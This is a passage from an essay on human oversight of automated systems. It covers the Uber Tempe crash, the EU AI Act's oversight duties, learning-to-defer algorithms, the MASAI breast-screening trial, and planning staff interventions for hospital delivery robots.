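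The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. She had completed at least three weeks of training, knew that Uber banned phones and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. She had a clear view and a working brake. Uber's mistakes don't remove her responsibility, since two parties can be at fault for the same death. If operators could never be responsible for looking away, people would have little reason to trust a test car with an operator in it.

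Her lawyer replied that after Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. The NTSB's findings support this argument more than its statement of probable cause suggests. The agency called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which decades of vigilance research also support.

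Uber also had evidence of the problem. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and then usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. It had no dedicated safety manager, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

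*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. But she did not need to if she was watching the road. The better objection is that Uber needed her to keep watching for hours, on a route where the car usually managed without her.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a second person back in each car, Volvo's emergency braking left on and a speed limit of 25 mph. It had also installed cameras that set off an alert in the car and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Its new software kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and in a simulation of the crash it began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Vasquez could have put down her phone, but she had no power to make any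 of these changes.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez was not doing hers. Elish discussed the crash before the NTSB had published its full findings about the phone. The idea explains the legal outcome better than her conduct, since prosecutors charged the person with the fewest ways to prevent the crash and declined to charge the company that had designed her job.

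### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to prevent such arrangements by setting requirements for human oversight in advance. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a welfare benefit. It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

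- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

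Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The duties in both articles fall on organisations, so an overseer who misses an error has not personally broken either article.

These requirements are better than a bare instruction to keep a human in the loop. But they set no minimum time per case, do not limit how many cases one person oversees, and do not protect an employee who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong. A regulator could decide that ten seconds is too short to oversee a system "effectively", but the text leaves that to interpretation. Making people aware of over-reliance may not help much, just as urging people to pay attention did not help the watchers in vigilance experiments. Article 14 also would not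 have applied directly to Uber's car in Europe, because the Act leaves road vehicles almost entirely to separate legislation.

Companies do not have to comply yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the oversight duties have not changed. Because of the delay, it will be at least a year before anyone can see how regulators enforce them.

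### Oversight as a loophole

Even strict enforcement would not answer the objection that Ben Green raised in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Wilson and colleagues quote at length. Suppose a government agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider biased or unreliable. The agency makes the algorithm acceptable by promising that an official will review every decision. That promise depends on what Green calls "an uninterrogated assumption", that people can oversee such decisions effectively. If they cannot, the public is still subject to the flawed algorithm, and the agency can blame the official for the algorithm's errors.

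Green argues that oversight rules create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the harm. Such a rule can be worse than no rule if the agency would otherwise have had to fix or abandon the algorithm. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

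A proposed European directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have created another such loophole. Wilson and colleagues note that it would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Companies would have had a reason to give someone a role even if that person could not change anything.

There is good evidence that people often oversee algorithms badly, including the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and the 2025 experiment that gave nurses misleading predictions. But the meta-analysis also found gains where people were better at the task than the AI, which suggests that people can filter out many of a weak algorithm's errors. This is less reassuring when an algorithm is usually better than its overseer but has a serious flaw affecting a few people.

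Defenders of human responsibility can accept much of this evidence and still want a person in charge. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares people who work with autonomous systems in medicine and war to dog handlers. A handler is responsible for what happens when they use a dog, even though nobody can predict everything it will do. Wood argues that thinking of people as handlers, not just users, makes it clear who is responsible for the results. AI systems that adapt to their surroundings will always be somewhat unpredictable, so the people using them need the understanding and judgement to use them responsibly.

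The comparison is useful because it makes responsibility depend on preparation. A handler usually knows the animal well and can keep it on the lead. An official who must approve an algorithm's decisions every few seconds without knowing how it reached them is in a very different position. Wood's argument is philosophical and does not show how many real overseers resemble handlers.

Elish also thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society for what it does. But she objects in *Moral Crumple Zones* that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's. A defender of oversight can agree and hold both the operator and the designer responsible. Green's criticism still applies to any agency that appoints an overseer without checking whether the person can do the job.

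### What real authority requires

An overseer can fairly be held responsible only if they have, at least, time, information, training, the power to stop the system, and protection from punishment for using that power. Vasquez had more of these than the idea of a moral crumple zone might suggest.

| Condition | Vasquez in Tempe | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two to four seconds if she was watching; 0.2 seconds after the alert | No minimum |
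| Information | A clear view of the road, but no warning that the software was suppressing braking | Overseers must be able to understand the system and interpret its output |
| Training | At least three weeks, including practice with jaywalking pedestrians | Required |
| Power to stop the system | She could brake, steer or press a knob | Required |
| No penalty for stopping it | The NTSB describes none | Not mentioned |

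Time is the easiest condition to check. A caseworker who has to approve 200 algorithmic decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the caseworker can review 48 cases and must approve the other 152 largely on trust. An employer who then disciplines the caseworker for missing an error among the 152 is punishing them for not doing a review they had no time to do.

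Protection from punishment matters because an overseer can have the formal power to override a system and still be afraid to use it. Suppose the caseworker thinks there is a 70% chance that the algorithm has wrongly refused somebody a benefit. Overriding it is probably right. But if managers discipline people for mistaken overrides and never for mistakenly agreeing with the algorithm, overriding carries a 30% risk of punishment and agreeing carries none, so the caseworker has a personal reason to let the refusal stand. Protection needs to cover only overrides that the overseer had good reason to make.

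The Tempe crash also shows that these conditions are not sufficient. A longer warning would have helped Vasquez, but more authority would not have kept her eyes on the road. The conditions are likely to help most when the overseer is already working on a case, like a caseworker reading an application, and least when the job is to wait for a rare failure. In that kind of job, the employer also has to guard against inattention, as Uber later did with cameras and second operators.

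Recent cases test the conditions only indirectly. Participants in the nursing experiment could disregard the AI but did not reliably recognise its mistakes. In Austin in January 2026, Waymo's remote assistant could have kept the car waiting behind the school bus but gave the wrong answer. Both cases suggest that the power to disagree is of little use to people who do not realise they should.

Nobody seems to have tested the five conditions by varying them one at a time. Wilson and colleagues still list how often people override AI systems among the questions for future research. An employer could run an experiment using past cases whose correct answers are known. It could give a random half of its overseers twice as long per case, and promise a separately chosen half that they won't be punished for a reasonable override. It could then count how many of the system's errors each group corrects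 and how many of the system's right answers each group overturns.

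## Designs that reduce the burden

More time and better protection make an overseer's job fairer, but they don't reduce the work. Designers can reduce it in three main ways: let the machine finish some cases alone and give people the rest, keep people in charge and have the machine look for their mistakes, or make the machine good enough to work without people. Researchers have tried versions of all three in breast screening, so it is a good place to compare them.

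### Training a program to hand over cases

The simplest way to divide cases between a program and a person is for the program to hand over any case where its confidence falls below a fixed level. This method, called rejection learning, ignores how good the person is at those cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed an alternative called learning to defer, which also accounts for the person's errors.

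For each past case, the developers need the correct answer *y* and the answer *d* that the person gave. The program produces its own answer *m* and sets a switch *s*, which is 0 if the program decides the case and 1 if it hands the case over. Training minimises the sum, over all the cases, of

(1 − *s*) × ℓ(*y*, *m*) + *s* × [ℓ(*y*, *d*) + γ].

Here ℓ is an answer's loss, for example 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and γ is a penalty for the person's time. The total includes the program's errors on the cases it keeps, and the person's errors and time on the cases it hands over. Rejection learning replaces everything in the square brackets with a constant, as if the person were equally reliable on every case.

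Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule for when to hand over. With a charge for the person's time, the program should hand over a case if

chance that the person is right − charge ≥ chance that the program is right.

This rule resembles the threshold in the team-utility model, but here the program applies it, and the person's chance of being right can vary by case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even less reliable on those, the program should decide them itself. The figures below are invented and use a charge of 5 percentage points.

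| Case | Program is right | Doctor is right | Who decides with a fixed 80% cut-off | Who decides with learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 98% | 97% | Program | Program |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 65% | 55% | Doctor | Program |
| Condition the doctor knows well | 85% | 97% | Program | Doctor |

The fixed cut-off gives the doctor the wrong one of these three cases. (Neither is reliable on the second, so a clinic that can take a biopsy should do that instead.)

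Learning to defer can also change what the program becomes good at. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case with two groups of patients, in which the expert is always right about the larger group and the program is too simple to learn both. If developers train the program on everyone, it will probably do badly on both groups. It should instead learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

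To train such a program, they add one more possible output, "ask the person", to the program's usual list of answers. The loss on each case is then

−log(probability given to the correct answer) − *r* × log(probability given to "ask the person"),

where *r* is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. The first part is ordinary log-loss. The second encourages the program to hand over the kinds of cases that the person has handled well.

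Most of the evidence for this method comes from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues altered real data to imitate inconsistent or biased people, and Mozannar and Sontag used artificial experts for their chest X-ray test. The method also assumes that people will perform as they did in the past. A doctor who used to see a mixture of cases may do worse, or better, on a day with only the cases a program could not settle. The penalty for consulting a person also doesn't depend on how busy that person is. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows developers to set this penalty separately from the one for an expert's error, but a fixed penalty would still send a hundred cases at once to one doctor.

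### The Swedish mammography trial

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a randomised trial in south-west Sweden that used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers.

A commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms expected at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more. For the riskiest 1%, the radiologists had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

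The trial ran from April 2021 to December 2022. The last row of the table comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, between screenings | 82 | 93 |

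The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The group had only 65 more meetings where two radiologists discuss difficult cases, so the work did not simply move there. But the trial did not measure how long readings took, so a reading that took longer because of the AI's marks would still count as one.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported that this rate was 12% lower with AI, with a range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore ruled out a 20% increase, as it had set out to do, but did not show a real reduction. Sensitivity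 was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been found within two years. Finding them early may save lives, though some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths.

MASAI is good evidence for dividing work by risk, but it did not test learning to defer. The program had a fixed cut-off and no model of the radiologists' strengths, and at least one person read every mammogram. The radiologists called back only 39% of the 655 women in the riskiest group, so they overruled about 400 of the program's strongest warnings. Judging these warnings was left to the radiologists, and the false-alarm rate depended on how well they did it.

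Studies in other countries have found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a similar change in Denmark cut reading work by 33.5% and raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging MASAI's results with those of two other prospective studies, because the studies addressed different questions. MASAI used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists call back few women. England has begun a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

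Many Swedish regions have already started using the method. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that starting takes little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems. That may be true for hospitals equipped and staffed like Sweden's, but the Thai eye clinics needed more.

### The machine as critic

Someone who sees a program's answer first may never form an opinion of their own. A program designed as a critic instead responds after the person has reached a judgement, pointing out something they may have missed. A warning system works in much the same way, and a search tool can supply evidence without a conclusion. With each design, the person has already worked on the case, so they can better judge whether the program's output is sound.

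In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ways of presenting a program's advice in an experiment with 199 people. Some saw a recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait for the recommendation or ask to see it. People in the last three conditions relied less on wrong recommendations than those who got the advice immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses a design by user ratings may choose the wrong one. The program gave an answer in every condition, so the experiment supports having people think first more directly than it supports a program that only criticises.

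MASAI used the same principle. Its radiologists knew the risk score from the start but were instructed to read the whole mammogram before turning on the program's marks. The trial did not compare this order with showing the marks immediately, so it cannot show how much the order contributed.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to separating the two roles. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so the researchers could work out what different arrangements would have found in the same women. Replacing one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a range from no change to 9% more. Using the AI as a third reader, which sent high-risk mammograms to a group discussion even if both radiologists had passed them, also did better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.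 But this added discussions and saved no readings, while replacing a radiologist saved one reading per woman.

A critic is therefore better suited to improving results than to saving work. Suppose people make 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a critic catches 30 of the errors but also questions 5% of the correct decisions. People then have about 78 warnings to review. At two minutes each, this takes just over two and a half hours, or about five minutes per corrected error. That is time well spent if the error is a missed cancer, but not if it is a misplaced comma.

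The arrangement fails if the warnings are so often wrong that people dismiss them, as many do with sepsis alerts. It can also fail if people make their first judgement carelessly because they expect the machine to catch their mistakes.

### Separating the work of doctors and AI

If people combine their judgement with a machine's badly, another solution is to stop asking them to. The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for this in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar says that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". Some disregard good advice and others follow bad advice, so he and Topol want each side to have its own part of the work. They suggest three arrangements:

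- The AI goes first, for example by preparing a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- Some cases go to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both.

The CheXpert experiment, in which radiologists gained nothing on average from the program, supports their diagnosis. But the first two arrangements still require someone to check the AI's work. A radiologist who relies on an AI summary has to trust that it includes the one old scan that matters, and someone has to read a drafted report before signing it. Only the third arrangement can remove the need for a human on a case, and it is the one they favour, according to Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*.

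Rajpurkar and Topol write that neither complete automation nor fully integrated assistance is the best solution on current evidence, and they want pilot programmes and a new form of clinical certification first. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, objects to the goal of complete automation itself and argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors.

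Autor and Manyika argue more broadly against automating too early. They compare imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon, which is no progress towards the other side. Their example is a "factory of the future" that General Motors opened in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1984. Its robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another, and the company closed the factory in 1992.

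The comparison suits a production line or a car journey, where one failure can stop everything. It suits mammograms less well, because each is a separate case. A program that can reliably clear half of them is useful even if it can never read the other half.

### An approved system that works alone

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received European certification for a program that reports clearly normal mammograms without any radiologist reading them, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026). The program is certified in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices in the European Union.

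Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the program could spare radiologists a lot of work. But it will not clear all of these, since many normal mammograms don't look clearly normal. Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026) reports that at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram the program doesn't clear, and that Vara attributes the system's safety mainly to a layer of checks around the model.

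Even for the mammograms the program clears, somebody has to take the images, repeat the poor ones, and notice relevant information that the images don't contain, such as symptoms. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 women called back were recalled because of symptoms they had reported. A clinic that lets a program clear images alone needs another way to identify such women.

The clinic also needs to check whether the program is missing cancers. To be 95% confident that radiologists would have spotted a cancer in fewer than one in 2,000 of the mammograms it cleared, they would have to reread about 6,000 of them and find no cancers. That is a small fraction of a national screening programme's images but a lot of work for a single hospital, so hospitals would do better to share the work.

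The mix of cases left to the radiologists also changes. Suppose 8 women in 1,000 have cancer and the program correctly clears 600 of those without it. The radiologists then read 400 mammograms, of which 2% show cancer instead of 0.8%. People detect common signals better than rare ones, so the higher rate may help radiologists find cancers, but they also lose most of the quick, easy cases. A clinic that assumes each reading will take as long as before may employ too few radiologists.

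Removing the last person can also cost more than it saves. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, Wang (2026) modelled screening 10,000 women every two years and followed the costs and health effects for 50 years. The study measured health in quality-adjusted life-years, where one is a year in full health.

| Readers | Cost, in millions of US dollars | Quality-adjusted life-years |
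|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 19.18 | 218,460 |
| One radiologist and AI | 18.86 | 218,476 |
| AI alone | 20.53 | 218,532 |

AI alone gave the best health results but was the most expensive option, even though no radiologists were paid for reading. It also produced more false positives, each of which leads to further tests. Compared with one radiologist and AI, it cost about $30,000 for each additional year of healthy life, which many health systems would consider worth paying. These results come from modelling rather than a trial, and they depended most on the AI's false-positive rate.

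The three remedies reduce different kinds of work, and each needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

| Remedy | Work it saves | When it fails | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the cases | Human work on the cases the machine takes over | The machine is confidently wrong, or people do badly on the cases they get | Errors among the cases the machine keeps, and people's accuracy on the rest |
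| Machine as critic | Later work caused by people's mistakes | Too many false warnings, or careless first judgements | Minutes spent per error corrected |
| Remove the person | All routine work on a task | The surroundings change, or an exception arises that nobody is ready for | How often someone still has to step in, and how long it takes |

### Mapping who depends on whom

Designers need to know where the machine will still depend on people, whichever remedy they choose. In interdependence mapping, they go through a job step by step and record who can do each step, who could help and what the helper would need. This puts the requirements of coactive design into practice, since a person can see, predict or direct only what matters to their own step.

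Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, set out a version for high-stakes systems:

1. Draw a diagram of the job with a separate lane for each person and machine.
2. Mark every point where something passes from one lane to another.
3. Go through a general list of failures at each of these points. The output may be wrong, for example, or change too much after a small change in the input.
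4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the actual job.
5. Trace what could cause it and what would happen next.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary program that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. A controller who does not have time to understand a recommendation may start ignoring the program, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. A designer who finds this problem on paper can still change the program easily. The paper offers no evidence that the method finds more problems than others do, but the method makes designers examine the handovers between program and person, which a test of stand-alone accuracy leaves out.

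The same exercise works for something much simpler, such as a hospital delivery robot that is carrying antibiotics and comes to a closed door.

| Step | Can the robot do it? | Who could help? | What would they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that the door is closed | Yes | Nobody needed | Nothing |
| Find out why | No | Ward staff | A message that the robot is waiting |
| Decide whether it may go through | Only if someone has given it the rules | Ward staff | The robot's load and destination |
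| Open the door | Only if the door has a motor it can control | Anyone nearby | A free hand and permission |
| Take another route | Yes, if there is one | The porters' desk | A map showing which doors are open |
| Arrange another delivery | No | A porter or nurse | The robot's location, and how urgent the drugs are |

A motorised door would solve only one of the six steps on the map, though a designer who had tested only the robot's navigation might conclude that the robot needs one. Staff may have closed the door to keep an infection from spreading, in which case opening it automatically would be worse than waiting. Before motorising any doors, the hospital needs a rule about which ones the robot may open and a person the robot can contact about the others.

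### When the robot gets stuck

The map also shows what should happen if nobody comes. The robot should fail safely, by moving to the side of the corridor so a bed can pass, and visibly, by alerting someone after a set time. A robot that waits silently may appear to be working normally, and the ward may not notice the problem until a patient's dose is late.

A robot's alert should include the context a person needs to respond. If it reads only "Robot 4 needs assistance," a nurse has to find the robot and work out what is wrong. If it reads "Robot 4 has waited three minutes at the east door of Ward 6 with antibiotics due at 2 p.m.," the nurse knows where to go and can judge whether the delivery can wait. The alert should also list anything the robot has already tried, so that nobody tries it again.

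In MASAI, when the software failed to analyse a mammogram, which happened 342 times, two radiologists read it as usual. This was safe because the old procedure was still running for the other half of the women in the trial. But if a hospital had cut its staff to match the reduced workload and its software stopped working for a day, the remaining staff would have about 80% more readings to do that day.

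The right number of reserve staff depends on how many machines can fail at the same time and how long each one's work can safely be delayed. A hospital can work through a backlog of screening results without keeping many people in reserve, because the results can usually wait a day or two, but antibiotics can't be delayed that long. A fire alarm may close every fire door at once, so that all the robots need help just when the staff are busiest. The best plan may be for the robots to park out of the way until the alarm is over.

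### Testing people and system together

A map can show what people will have to do. To find out how well they will do it, the developer or buyer needs a joint test, in which those people use the system under realistic conditions before its release. Madras and colleagues likewise argue that, in training, developers should evaluate the whole decision process rather than the model by itself.

For a diagnostic program, the test could go as follows:

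1. Collect past cases whose correct answers are known, including some that the program gets badly wrong.
2. Have staff decide some cases alone and others with the program, assigning the cases at random, and score the program alone on all of them.
3. Keep the usual workload and interruptions.
4. Record everybody's time, including that of colleagues who answer questions or take over cases.
5. Compare the errors and total human minutes of the three arrangements.

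The test needs cases in which the program is badly wrong, as the experiment with nurses showed, and enough of them to estimate how often staff catch its errors. If staff catch 18 of 20 errors, the true catch rate could be from about 68% to 99%. If they catch 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%.

If the program is wrong in one case out of 100, a realistic test needs 20,000 cases to include 200 errors. Testers can save time by including a higher proportion of errors, but people notice frequent problems more easily than rare ones, so the test will overestimate how many errors they catch in routine work. One solution is to run the shorter test first and then occasionally slip a past case with a known error into the routine workload.

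Before the joint test, it is useful to run the program silently alongside normal work, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model. Without putting any patient at risk, this shows how many alerts staff would get, but not how they would respond. After the joint test, the hospital can start with one ward and keep counting. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and what happens to patients, and to publish the results openly.

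### A budget for interventions

A buyer can put the results into an intervention budget, which lists every kind of help the system is likely to need. The example below uses invented figures for a hospital that plans to make 200 deliveries a day with ten robots.

| Intervention | Expected per day | Minutes each | Who does it | Who pays | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading supplies | 200 | 1 | Nurses | Wards | 60 in an hour, after the morning pharmacy round |
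| Helping at a closed door | 20 | 3 | Nurses | Wards | 10 at once, after a fire alarm |
| Fetching a stuck robot | 2 | 15 | Porters | Transport department | 3 in an hour, when a lift fails |
| Cleaning and charging | 10 | 6 | Porters | Transport department | None |
| Guiding a robot remotely | 10 | 2 | Supplier's staff | Supplier | 10 at once, after a network fault |

The total is 370 minutes a day. If each delivery used to take a porter four minutes, the robots save 800 minutes of porter time, for a net saving of 430 minutes, or about seven hours. The transport department's figures would show a saving of about 11 and a half hours, because they would leave out the four hours and 20 minutes that nurses spend on the robots. A nurse's hour also usually costs more than a porter's, so the hospital should convert the minutes into money before it decides.

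The buyer should then change the figures to see which ones matter. Doubling the number of closed doors adds only an hour a day. But if unloading takes three minutes instead of one, because the nurse has to enter a code and sign for the drugs, that adds 400 minutes and wipes out nearly the whole saving.

The peak column needs a separate calculation. If ten robots get stuck at closed doors together and each needs three minutes of help, two porters take 15 minutes to free them all. Freeing them in six minutes takes five people. If the hospital cannot spare five, it needs fewer robots, doors that the robots can open themselves once the alarm is over, or a rule that urgent drugs never travel by robot.

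Before signing, the buyer can ask the supplier for intervention counts from another hospital that already uses the robots, and after three months it can compare the budget with its own records. The contract could state how many interventions a day the price is based on and require the supplier to pay for staff time beyond that. The supplier would then have a reason to count and reduce interventions.
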